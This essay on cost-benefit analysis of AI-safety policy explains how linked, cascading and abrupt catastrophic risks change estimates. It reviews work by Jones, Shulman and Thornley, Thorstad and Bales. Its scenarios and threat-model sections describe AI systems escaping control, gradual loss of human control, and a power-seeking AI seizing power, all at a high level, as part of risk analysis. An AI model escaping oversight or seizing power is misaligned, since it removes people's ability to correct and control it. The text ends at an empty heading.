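# Estimating the effects of AI policy when catastrophic risks are linked and can change abruptly

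## How the value of a risk-reducing AI policy is usually calculated

Governments can lower the chance that artificial intelligence leads to a catastrophe by funding safety research, regulating the companies that build the most capable systems, or slowing the training of new ones. All of these cost money or delay useful products, so economists try to estimate whether a given policy's benefits justify the expense or delay. A catastrophic risk here means the chance of harm on the scale of millions of deaths or the breakdown of social order. Existential catastrophes, from which humanity could not recover, are a subset.

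Analysts usually value a risk-reducing AI policy with cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies have applied to pollution and road safety for decades. The analyst takes one catastrophe, estimates how much the policy would lower its probability, and puts a money value on the deaths avoided. The result is a single-risk estimate, which holds everything else fixed. That may be a poor simplification for AI, because several catastrophes could share a cause, one crisis could set off another, and risk could jump when AI systems reach some level of capability.

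### The basic sum

Suppose that each of the 340 million people in the United States faces a 10% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe over the next twenty years, and that a policy would cut this baseline risk to 9%. The absolute reduction is one percentage point, and the relative reduction is 10%. Multiplying the absolute reduction by the population gives 3.4 million expected lives saved, where "expected" means averaged over all possible futures. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the policy saves the whole population in one future out of 100 and doesn't change the death toll in the other 99.

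To calculate expected lives saved from a relative reduction, an analyst also needs the baseline risk. A 10% relative cut to a 1% risk saves 340,000 expected lives, a tenth as many as the same relative cut to a 10% risk. A relative reduction estimated at one baseline may not hold at another. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a rule that moves computing power from customers to safety research. In a scenario where the probability of catastrophe starts at 75%, the rule lowers it to 51%, a relative cut of about a third. Where it starts at 25%, the rule lowers it to 14%, which is a smaller absolute cut but a larger relative one.

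Analysts convert lives saved into money using the value of a statistical life. The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay an average of $100 to lower their own risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. This would prevent one death in the group on average, and the group would pay $10 million for it, which is the value of a statistical life in this example. The figure adds up what many people would pay for slightly more safety, not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. Most of the underlying evidence comes from the extra wages that workers earn in dangerous jobs. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024) gives a central value of $10.7 million in 2022 dollars. The Department of Transportation's current figure, from its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation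 of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), is $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

If each life is valued at a round $10 million, 3.4 million expected lives are worth $34 trillion. That is more than the US economy produces in a year. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of gross domestic product (GDP) at a little over $310 billion, which implies a total of about $31 trillion. Analysts then discount benefits that arrive later. If the whole benefit came at the end of the twenty years, a 3% annual rate would reduce it to about $19 trillion and a 7% rate to about $9 trillion.

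The analyst then compares this benefit with the policy's cost. For pollution rules, the cost is mostly higher prices and taxes. AI policies can also cost people services they would otherwise have had. For example, Gan counts both the computing power that customers give up and the later arrival of better models. If benefits exceed costs, the policy passes the test, which means that the people who gain could in principle compensate those who lose, whether or not they actually do.

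EPA describes the $10 million figure as a value for small reductions in risk, up to 1 in 1,000 a year. The policy above is within that range, because one percentage point over twenty years averages 1 in 2,000 a year. A policy that removed the entire 10% risk would be well outside it. EPA also warns that applying a figure based on ordinary risks to catastrophic ones may introduce bias.

### How much to spend

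The basic calculation applies to a policy whose size has already been chosen. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asked what size would be best. Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least that high. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that is about 5% of GDP a year.

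This leaves out whether the money would achieve anything, and the model is there to add it. A representative person has income y, spends x of it on reducing the risk during a first period of about ten years, and consumes the rest. The person chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V

where u is the utility of consumption, δ(x) is the probability of extinction at the end of the period, V is the value of life after it, and β discounts the future. Spending is at its best level when one more dollar of safety is worth exactly the consumption it displaces. If s is the share of income that goes on safety, this condition becomes

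s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here η is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1% more, and v is the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption. Jones takes v to be about 180, which is $10 million divided by average consumption of $56,000. With a risk of 1% and an η of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

For the full results Jones specifies how risk falls with spending:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

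The risk without any spending, δ₀, is 1% in the baseline. The share of that risk that spending can remove, φ, is one half. N is the number of people who each spend x, and α measures how effective the spending is. Jones sets α so that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

The best level of spending in this baseline is 15.8% of GDP a year. It falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is half as large and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. These figures exclude future generations. Including one future generation as large as the present population raises the baseline answer to 29.5%. Jones then ran the model 10 million times, drawing δ₀ evenly from 0% to 2% and varying most of the other parameters just as widely. The average answer was 8.1% of GDP, and spending at least 1% was best in 65% of runs. In 33% the best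 amount was zero, generally because the risk was tiny or the money did little to reduce it. The high answers arise because people value their own remaining lives at many times their annual consumption.

However, the size of these numbers is a problem, because the policy fails a basic comparison of costs and benefits. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, or about $134,000 a person. In Jones's baseline, this spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 a person at $10 million a life. The discrepancy seems to come from a mismatch of units, because Jones counts the risk reduction from ten years of spending but compares the value of life, measured in years of consumption, with only one year of the cost.

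The more modest case for spending 1% of GDP has the same problem. Spending that much for ten years costs about $8,500 per person and, on Jones's baseline assumptions, buys safety worth roughly $3,300. With everything else unchanged, the spending breaks even when the initial risk is about 2.5%. That is above Jones's baseline of 1% but below the median answers of 5% or 10% in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites. Spending 1% of GDP can therefore still be justified, but only with a higher initial risk, more effective spending, or some weight on future generations. Counting the full cost would also lower the 65% figure.

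### Catastrophe policy without longtermism

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply cost-benefit analysis to a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use published estimates to derive a risk of about 1.85% that such a catastrophe happens in the next decade. This gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in one, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

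The package includes research on AI safety, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, and arms control. Shulman and Thornley project that it would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of dying in one falls by about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 expected lives among 330 million people. They deliberately make their other assumptions unfavourable, valuing each life at $7 million and applying a 7% discount rate with every benefit arriving at the end of the decade. The package is still worth $646 billion. On the values they think more reasonable, which include a cut of 0.5 points, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

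The result depends almost entirely on the assumed 0.1-point cut in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure by asking the reader to imagine many worlds that fit our present evidence, and to accept that the package would avert a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and it may well be, but they do not derive the figure from the individual measures. There is some room for error, because with their cautious values the package would break even at a cut of about 0.06 points.

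Shulman and Thornley chose this method over a prominent longtermist argument that many people worried about extinction find more natural. Longtermism, as they use the word, is a particular concern for how the long-run future goes. The argument holds that extinction would be an overwhelming moral loss because so many future people would never exist. Shulman and Thornley object to basing government policy on this argument because many citizens reject its premise, and because accepting it would justify extreme sacrifices today for minuscule reductions in existential risk. For example, a government that cut pensions and medical care to build sealed underground colonies would lose the support of most voters.

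They also think little would be lost, because the best measures against extinction already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and further spending brings steeply diminishing returns. Longtermists can still persuade fellow citizens. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for refuges that help civilisation recover, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on them.

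This approach is appealing partly because agencies already use it, but that reason has become weaker. Feldscher (2026) reported in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that the EPA decided in January 2026 to stop putting a money value on health benefits when it sets air pollution limits, while still counting the costs to industry.

### Four assumptions

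These calculations tend to assume that risks are independent, that policies are small, that risk responds smoothly, and that analysts know the probabilities well enough. Jones relaxes some of these assumptions, as do Shulman and Thornley.

Shulman and Thornley explicitly assume that catastrophic risks are independent, meaning that one catastrophe would not change the probability of another. They take century-long risks of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war, multiply the chances of avoiding each, and subtract the result from 1 to get a combined risk of 17%. They acknowledge that the risks may be positively correlated but judge that this would make little difference to the total. They also describe nuclear war as leaving humanity more exposed to other catastrophes, but the dollar figures do not include this effect. Jones studies AI alone and includes other dangers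 in the discount factor β. This treats the background risk, meaning all the risk that the policy leaves untouched, as a constant that spending on AI cannot change.

A policy is small if it leaves incomes and the value of other policies roughly unchanged. Jones drops the assumption about incomes. In the model, consumption becomes more valuable as safety spending reduces it, which is essential when the best level of spending might be 15% of GDP. But the model has only one policy, so nothing competes or overlaps with it. Shulman and Thornley keep a fixed value per life. Their package costs about $40 billion a year, which is small relative to the economy, and they estimate its effect as a whole, which avoids adding up overlapping benefits. They also explain how benefits overlap. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and, if it does, a 10% chance that it causes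 an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research might halve the first probability, and early detection might halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would reduce it by only another quarter of a point.

Jones assumes that risk changes smoothly. On the exponential curve, each extra dollar lowers the risk by slightly less than the last, and the risk never changes suddenly at any level of spending or AI capability. In later slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) adds that harms from AI can come quickly even if the benefits arrive slowly, though a fast rise in risk can still be smooth. Shulman and Thornley spread the century's risk evenly over its decades instead of using a curve, but concede in a note that the most dangerous period for AI may come later than the next ten years.

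Jones accounts for uncertainty in the probabilities more fully than Shulman and Thornley do, since the 10 million runs cover a wide range of values. But the results depend on the ranges chosen. Allowing δ₀ to be as high as 10% raises the share of runs that favour spending at least 1% of GDP from 65% to 86.5%. Shulman and Thornley rely on published judgements and argue that rough numbers are enough if the policy is still justified under cautious ones. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) questions work such as Jones's for assuming that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm people, without asking what incentives it would have to help them.

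### An invented example with two risks

Two hypothetical risks show how these assumptions affect an estimate. Risk A is loss of control of an AI system, and Risk B is an engineered pandemic that AI has made easier to start. In this example, each has a 10% probability of occurring over the next twenty years, and either one would kill all 340 million people in the United States. These figures were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and are not forecasts.

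The single-risk estimate for a policy that cuts the probability of A from 10% to 9% is $34 trillion, as before, and the estimate for an equal cut to B is the same. Neither calculation uses any information about the other risk. The two 10% figures do not determine the probability that both A and B happen within the twenty years, which could be anywhere from zero, if each rules out the other, to 10%, if neither happens without the other.

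## What it means for catastrophic risks to depend on each other

Two catastrophes are independent if finding out that one of them will happen would leave the probability of the other unchanged. In the invented example, loss of control of an AI system (A) and an AI-assisted pandemic (B) each have a 10% probability over twenty years. If they are independent, B happens in 10% of the futures that contain A and in 10% of the futures that don't, so both happen in 1% of all futures. Formally, independence means that

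P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

and any other joint probability makes the two risks dependent. Above 1% the dependence is positive, because each catastrophe is more common in futures that contain the other. Below 1% it is negative. The definition has no direction: if B is more common in futures with A, then A is also more common in futures with B, whichever of them came first and whether or not either caused the other.

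### The chance of at least one catastrophe

Adding the two probabilities counts the futures with both catastrophes twice, so the analyst has to subtract them once:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The joint probability lies between zero and the smaller of the two separate probabilities, so the total is at least the larger probability and at most their sum, capped at 100%. In the example, the total is 10% if A and B always happen together, 19% if they are independent and 20% if they cannot both happen. For the United States, these totals correspond to 34 million, 64.6 million and 68 million expected deaths.

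The same bounds apply to three or more risks. For Shulman and Thornley's century-long risks of 10%, 3% and 5%, the total must lie between 10% and 18%, so their figure of 17% is close to the maximum. Their judgement that correlation would make little difference holds if the risks tend to exclude each other, but strong positive correlation could lower the total substantially, towards 10%.

This holds only if the separate probabilities are right. An analyst who estimated B in isolation may have left out the pandemics that a loss of control would cause. Accounting for the link would then raise the probability of B and leave the total unchanged. Also, if the catastrophes don't kill everyone, two that happen together may do more damage than two in separate futures.

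Suppose a policy halves the probability of A, removing A from 5% of futures. The fall in total risk depends on how often B occurs in those futures once A is gone. The total falls by the full 5 points if B never occurs in them, and not at all if B always does. If the risks are independent, B occurs in a tenth of them, so the total falls by 4.5 points, from 19% to 14.5%. For the same reason, the $34 trillion estimate for cutting A from 10% to 9% falls by a tenth, to $30.6 trillion.

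A correction of a tenth is small compared with the other errors in such estimates, but it grows with the other risk. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) uses the fact that the chance of surviving several independent risks is the product of the chances of surviving each. Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the first chance to 9% gives a 3.6% chance of surviving both, while raising the second to 80% gives only 3.2%, even though the second increase is eight times as large in percentage points.

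People seem to find it hard to divide money well among independent risks. Elga and colleagues asked participants to divide a hypothetical $100 million among three such risks, telling them how likely each disaster was and how much the money would reduce that likelihood. On average, they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. In an online exchange about the study, Elga agreed with a reader that the extra value of reducing a larger risk is modest when every risk is below about 10%. For example, if the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, a small improvement in the first is worth 10% more than the same improvement in the second.

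### Five kinds of dependence

A common cause is a condition that raises the probability of several catastrophes at once. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a reckless race between AI developers. If the race happens, A and B each have a 40% probability, independently of each other, and without it neither can happen. Each still has a 10% probability overall, but both now occur in 4% of futures, and the chance of at least one is 16%. Halving the probability of A by technical means would lower that chance by 3 points. Halving the chance of a race would lower it by 8 points, but an estimate that covered only A would show a reduction of 5.

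In a cascade, one crisis makes the next more likely or more severe. For example, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how AI-enabled cyberattacks could raise the chance of war. Preventing the first crisis also prevents some of what would have followed, but preventing the second doesn't stop the first. Crises can also combine. Brennan (2019), in *Combination existential risks*, notes that other animals' extinctions often have many causes and suggests that human extinction might too. For instance, a nuclear war could shrink the population and a pandemic could shrink it further. In some combinations, neither event would cause extinction without the other. An analyst who looked at either event alone would then put its existential risk at zero, even though preventing either one would prevent the extinction.

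Risks can also depend on each other through a shared safeguard. If a company relies on one monitoring system to catch both AI systems that are escaping control and users who want help with pathogens, a single fault lets both through.

Pre-emption, by contrast, makes the dependence negative. If one catastrophe kills everyone, a later one can't, so at most one of them can happen. The total risk is then the sum of the two probabilities, but a policy against the earlier catastrophe reduces the total by less than it reduces that catastrophe's probability, because the people it saves still face the later one. Suppose that A would always come first and that B has a one-in-nine chance of happening if A has not. Each has a 10% probability overall, so the total is 20%. Halving A's probability lowers the total to about 15.6%, a fall of about 4.4 percentage points instead of 5.

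With shared uncertainty, two risks look linked because both estimates depend on the same unknown fact. For example, nobody knows whether the training methods that keep present AI systems obedient would still work on far more capable ones. If the methods fail, a system might escape control, and it might also help an attacker make a pathogen. Suppose the chance of failure is 50%, and that A and B each have an independent 20% probability if the methods fail and zero probability if they work. Each risk is then 10%, the probability of both is 2%, and the probability of at least one is 18%. The calculation has the same form as the one for the race, but a government can discourage a race, and it can't change whether an existing method will work. It can pay for research to find out, after which analysts would replace both 10% figures with 20% or with zero.

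Shared uncertainty also links the same risk at different dates. If superintelligent AI is impossible, it is impossible in every century, so the risk from it in one century is not independent of the risk in another. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Talbot Page's remark that for such a hypothesis "there is only one 'trial'".

### Why correlation does not settle a policy's effect

Suppose A and B always occur together, with a probability of 10%. An analyst cannot determine from this perfect correlation what halving the probability of A would achieve, because at least three causal explanations are consistent with it.

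A might cause B. An AI system that has escaped control releases a pathogen, and no pandemic starts in any other way. Preventing half of the escapes then prevents half of the pandemics. Or B might cause A, if governments overwhelmed by a pandemic hand essential services to AI systems without proper checks. Blocking half of the losses of control would leave every pandemic in place, and a pandemic is enough to kill everyone in this example. A third factor, such as the theft of a powerful model, might also cause both, and the thieves' pandemic would go ahead whether or not someone managed to contain the model. The total starts at 10% in each case, and this is where it ends up:

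| Causal story | After halving A | After halving B | After halving the third factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A causes B | 5% | 10% | no such factor |
| B causes A | 10% | 5% | no such factor |
| A third factor causes both | 10% | 10% | 5% |

A single-risk estimate would put the value of halving A at $170 trillion in every row, because halving A prevents 17 million expected deaths from A. That value is correct in the first row, but the policy saves nobody in the other two.

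The correlation is misleading because it describes futures in which nobody has intervened. A policy changes how those futures unfold, so the correlation may no longer hold. If B causes A, then B occurs without A in 5% of futures with the policy and in none without it.

For ordinary hazards, researchers can sometimes use experiments or long records to distinguish between causal explanations. There are no records of AI catastrophes on this scale, so analysts have to argue from mechanisms. They have to explain who would have to do what for one event to cause the other, and whether they could still do it once the policy was in force. Even a carefully chosen correlation coefficient in a risk model doesn't provide this information.

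### Thorstad on background risk

The correction for pre-emption can be very large when the background risk is high. Suppose there is a 1% chance of extinction from a biological catastrophe in 2030 and, if humanity survives that, a 99% chance of extinction from AI in 2040. The chance of surviving both is 99% of 1%, or 0.99%. Removing the biological risk raises it to 1%. Without the AI risk, removing the biological risk would have raised the chance of survival from 99% to 100%, a gain 100 times as large. The biological policy would still give everyone another ten years of life in one future out of 100, which is worth having, but an estimate that considered only the biological risk would count whole lifetimes. Cutting the AI risk from 99% to 98% would double the chance of survival, so the example also supports working on the larger risk.

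The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that prominent estimates have overlooked this. The main target is a 2017 calculation by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological extinction by 1% of its existing level. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, which puts 10¹⁶ years of life at stake. On the highest of their three estimates of the risk, between 0.5% and 2% a century, each year of life saved would cost from $0.125 to $0.50. (The published upper figure is $5, apparently a slip, since the stated inputs give $0.50.)

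This assumes that nothing else ends humanity first. Thorstad introduces a constant risk of extinction per century, r, made up of a biological part b and a non-biological part n, and supposes for simplicity that the two never strike in the same century. Ten billion people live 10¹² years of life in a century, so the expected future is very nearly

10¹² × (1 − r) / r

life-years. If the spending takes 1% off b in every century, the total risk becomes r − 0.01b, and the expected future grows by

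10¹² × 0.01b / (r × (r − 0.01b))

If r is 20%, close to what several well-known writers on existential risk believe, the cost per life-year rises to between $50 and $200. Thorstad thinks it more plausible that spending today would lower the risk only in this century. In that case the gain is 10¹² × 0.01b / r, and the cost per life-year is between $250 and $1,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. Biosecurity looked at least 200 times more cost-effective than these charities on the original figures, but with both changes it is 2.5 to 10 times less cost-effective.

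Nearly all of this comes from the length of the future. If the risk stays at 20% per century, getting through this century adds about five centuries of life on average, counting the present one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed ten thousand centuries, 2,000 times as many.

At a background risk of 1% per century, the first revision hardly changes the costs on the two lower estimates of biological risk, but only because two effects happen to cancel out. The risk shortens the expected future a hundredfold, from ten thousand centuries to a hundred, while the revision also makes the benefit of the spending permanent, which multiplies its value by a hundred. When the benefit lasts only for this century, the costs on those two estimates are about a hundred times the original ones.

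*High risk, low reward*, a companion paper, makes a simpler and more general version of the argument. Suppose each century is worth v and carries a risk r, and a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction f. The policy then lowers the risk by f × r, and surviving the century is worth v / r. The product is f × v, so the policy's value doesn't depend on how dangerous the world is. Halving a 20% risk is worth as much as halving a 2% risk. If the policy instead cuts risk by a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. One point off a 20% risk is worth a tenth as much as one point off a 2% risk. Stressing how high the risks are may therefore weaken the case for work to reduce them.

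The original calculation has a further problem, which Thorstad raises only in a footnote. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the probability of catastrophe and the length of the future separately and then multiplied them, although a risky world will usually have a short future. This is another case of shared uncertainty, because both quantities depend on how risky the world is. Suppose it is equally likely that the world is risky, with a 2% chance of biological extinction this century and 10¹⁴ life-years at stake, or safe, with no such chance and 2 × 10¹⁶ life-years ahead. Multiplying the average risk by the average future gives an expected loss about a hundred times too large, because it counts a risk to the long future that exists only in the safe world.

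### The replies

Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) put existential risk this century at one in six, replied to *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* in an online discussion. Ord accepts the paper's arithmetic and had made broadly the same point about high risk in the book, but objects to calling earlier work mistaken when it merely starts from different assumptions. Ord agrees that if risk stays high for ever, the value of reducing it today falls from "overwhelming" to "large", close to its value for people who are already alive. But permanent high risk seems to Ord a more contentious assumption than humanity lasting as long as a typical species.

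Ord also argues that uncertainty about the long run favours the larger estimates. The nautilus family has lasted about 500 million years. A 1 in 400 chance that humanity will last as long adds 1.25 million years to its expected future, which is more than the million years that Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* makes a similar argument. If there is a 10% chance that humanity could ever reach a state of almost no risk, and a 10% chance that it would get there if the present danger is averted, the value of averting that danger falls by a factor of 100. That reduction is small compared with the vast populations that some longtermists think possible.

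This seems right as a point about averages, and it is a reason not to treat any constant risk as certain. But it also means that nearly all of the value lies in futures that are unlikely to happen. Ord concedes that a better critique may be that expected value is a poor guide when so much of it comes from the extreme end of the distribution. One commenter on *Contra Thorstad* added that the argument now needs extra premises that funders may not share, including that some technology could reduce every other risk to almost nothing.

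The value of reducing extinction risk now depends on how that risk changes later. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* models a policy that cuts the risk by one ten-thousandth of its level for five years. If risk and the value of each year stay constant, the policy is worth about four hours of the world as it is now. If risk is high at first and then drops, it is worth about three days. Adding a second dangerous period later reduces that value by only about a fifth. So a policy can be valuable even if permanent safety doesn't follow the present danger, though long periods of low risk add a great deal to its value.

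Most of this dispute doesn't matter for estimates that count only people now alive. Jones, and Shulman and Thornley, look a decade or two ahead, and over that period an independent background risk of 10% reduces the benefit by about a tenth. The background risk would have to be something like the 99% in the example above to overturn their conclusions by itself.

Shorter-term estimates still assume that a policy doesn't change the background risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests that AI may be a danger humanity faces once, during a transition, and that a benign superintelligence could then suppress the other existential risks. If so, making AI safe would also lower n, and holding n fixed would understate the benefit. The effect can be large even without a superintelligence. In Thorstad's first revision, with r at 20% and b at 2%, biosecurity costs $50 per life-year. If the same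 spending also cut every other risk by 1%, because pandemics tend to set off other disasters, the cost would be about $5.

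## How AI-related crises can cause or worsen one another

No AI catastrophe on this scale has happened, so arguments that one AI-related crisis would lead to another rely mainly on proposed mechanisms. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Adam Bales (2025) argues step by step from familiar harms to existential catastrophe. A polycrisis is a set of crises in different systems, such as health, finance and politics, that do more damage together than they would separately.

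The argument assumes that AI keeps improving and spreading, but that no single actor dominates, people can keep up with the pace of change, and no AI system pursues a goal without limit. It therefore concerns dangers that could build up without a superintelligent system suddenly seizing power.

### Three claims about interacting harms

The first claim is that AI will cause several kinds of harm. People could misuse it for cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation and developing weapons, including biological ones. AI could also cause harm without malice if systems that run hospitals or power grids fail, automation lowers wages or destroys jobs, or wealth and power become concentrated among a few people and countries. To give a sense of scale, Bales cites the WannaCry cyberattack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million.

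The second claim is that these harms will interact and do much more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone. Some links are obvious, such as hackers stealing and spreading the knowledge needed to build a new weapon. But Bales relies mostly on the more general idea that some harms weaken society's ability to deal with all the others. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken governments. A run of emergencies could use up money, staff and public patience, much as Covid at its peaks left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people with private hospitals and gated communities might see less need to act, and disinformation could stop everyone else from agreeing on what the problems are.

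A society weakened by AI-related unrest would also be more exposed to other catastrophes, such as pandemics. Like a reckless race between AI developers, the unrest would be a common cause of several catastrophes. An estimate that counted only the people killed in the unrest itself would therefore miss most of the benefit of preventing it.

Bales acknowledges in footnotes that interaction can also reduce harm. A dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms, and governments that use AI well might become more capable. Bales leaves these possibilities out because the paper is about futures that go badly. That is a sensible way to look for dangers, but a policy estimate has to average over good futures too, and including them can change the sign of a policy's effect. In the invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance of an alarming AI accident that kills few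 people but makes governments act. Loss of control (A) and an AI-assisted pandemic (B) each have a 5% probability if the accident happens and 11.25% if it doesn't, so each still has a 10% probability overall. Suppose also that A and B are independent once we know whether the accident happened. A policy that prevented the accident would then raise the chance of at least one catastrophe from 18.9% to 21.2%.

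The third claim is that the interacting harms could cause or amount to an existential catastrophe, and Bales describes three routes:

- **Concentrated power.** A few people, companies or countries take most of the benefits of AI and use surveillance and autonomous weapons to stay in control. Disinformation and weak institutions make it harder to stop them.
- **Gradual loss of control.** Competition pushes organisations to hand more decisions to AI, until any group that stepped back would lose to its rivals. The AI systems might then raise GDP, for instance, at the expense of people's wellbeing.
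- **Takeover.** An AI system that seeks power finds it easier to seize, because people have already handed much of it over and can't organise a response.

The first two routes need not kill anyone, so a calculation based on the value of a statistical life would give them little or no weight. They count as existential catastrophes because they could permanently prevent a much better future, which requires the bad outcome to last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that it is easier to show that AI could cause severe disruption than to show that the result would be permanent. Bales explains that reversing course would be hard because elites might benefit and no group would want to give up AI alone, but these obstacles would have to last for a very long time.

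Bales concludes that this kind of catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve more study, but doesn't argue that it is likely or that it already justifies countermeasures. Bales also gives no probabilities. To estimate the probability of such a catastrophe, an analyst would have to multiply the probabilities of the three claims, each conditional on the ones before it. For example, made-up values of 80%, 50% and 10% would give 4%.

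Total risk can be high even if the individual risks don't interact. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists a gradual transfer of power to AI as one of several independent catastrophic risks, and argues that making AI systems do what their users intend would remove only one of them. "Independent" here seems to mean that each catastrophe could happen without the others, so one could still make another more likely.

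### Sudden and gradual routes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is a single abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligent system with the wrong goal. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions from different AI systems gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from.

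Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a scenario set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, hackers can get into household devices, and constant surveillance has destroyed trust in government. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Financial markets crash and riots break out. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, while AI systems in healthcare and communications begin to fail. Governments are too busy with crises at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

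The scenario illustrates Kasirzadeh's argument that even a modest disturbance could bring down a fragile society, but it is weak evidence for that argument because blackouts on three continents would be a disaster in a healthy society too. Showing that the earlier damage matters would require comparing the effects of the same attack on a fragile society and a healthy one.

Decisive and accumulative risks also overlap. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that a gradual process may contain recognisable incidents and may contribute to a later catastrophe. In Bales's takeover route, for example, gradual damage makes a decisive event more likely. Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI development for decisive risks, and a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share data for accumulative ones. If the overlap is large, this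 monitoring would also lower decisive risk, and an estimate of its benefit that counted only the prevention of slow collapse would be too low.

One objection is that societies recover, since past civilisations collapsed without human extinction. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of Covid and its economic effects showed. This connectedness is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but not to expect it to be permanent.

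There is also evidence that repeated shocks can strengthen societies rather than weaken them. In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (2024), the archaeologist Philip Riris and colleagues studied population declines over 30,000 years. They found that populations that faced frequent disturbances became better at resisting later downturns and recovering from them. The disturbances included volcanic eruptions, warfare and drying climates, according to Bournemouth University (2024). The finding may not apply to AI-related crises, because these populations survived and their neighbours were often unaffected, whereas the worry about AI is that many places could fail at once.

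The lasting damage depends largely on how often the shocks arrive. Suppose each shock uses up 10 points of a society's capacity to respond, out of 100, and the society rebuilds 4 points a year. Shocks three years apart do no lasting damage. If they come every year, the sixteenth uses up the last of the capacity. The historical finding suggests that societies might rebuild faster with experience, which would make the accumulative route less likely.

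### How crises spread between systems

Researchers at the Cascade Institute (2025), a Canadian research centre, distinguish slow stresses from fast triggers. Stresses build up over years and make a system less stable, and a trigger then pushes it into crisis. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, opaque securities based on overpriced housing had tied banks closely together. The collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers then triggered the crisis. Crises in different systems can then become linked in several ways.

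Crises can be linked by a common stress, which weakens two or more systems at once. Ageing populations have done this in many rich countries by raising the demand for healthcare while shrinking the workforce. With AI, the stress could be growing dependence on the same few models. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that failures may become correlated if essential institutions share models or infrastructure. For example, a flaw in one model could disrupt both banks and hospitals.

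A domino effect is a cascade that crosses from one system to another. Covid, for example, led governments to spend heavily to support their economies, and this spending helped cause inflation. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives an AI example in which a race to develop AI raises international tensions, and an authoritarian regime then uses AI in a cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system.

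Crises can also reinforce each other. Economic turmoil can bring to power nationalist leaders who cut ties with the world economy and make the turmoil worse. Some researchers see this pattern in Venezuela and Turkey. Bales describes a similar loop for AI, in which disinformation disrupts society and raises unemployment, and the resulting alienation makes people more receptive to disinformation.

The strength of a feedback loop matters a great deal. If each round adds harm equal to a fraction g of the round before, an initial harm H grows to

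H / (1 − g)

as long as g is below 1. The total is twice the initial harm if g is 0.5 and ten times if g is 0.9. If g is 1 or more, the harm keeps growing until something else stops it. A policy that lowered g from 0.9 to 0.8 would halve the total, while one that lowered it from 0.5 to 0.4 would reduce the total by only a sixth. So two policies that weaken a loop by the same amount can differ greatly in value, and for the AI loop above nobody has a reliable estimate of g.

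### AI models that are dangerous only in combination

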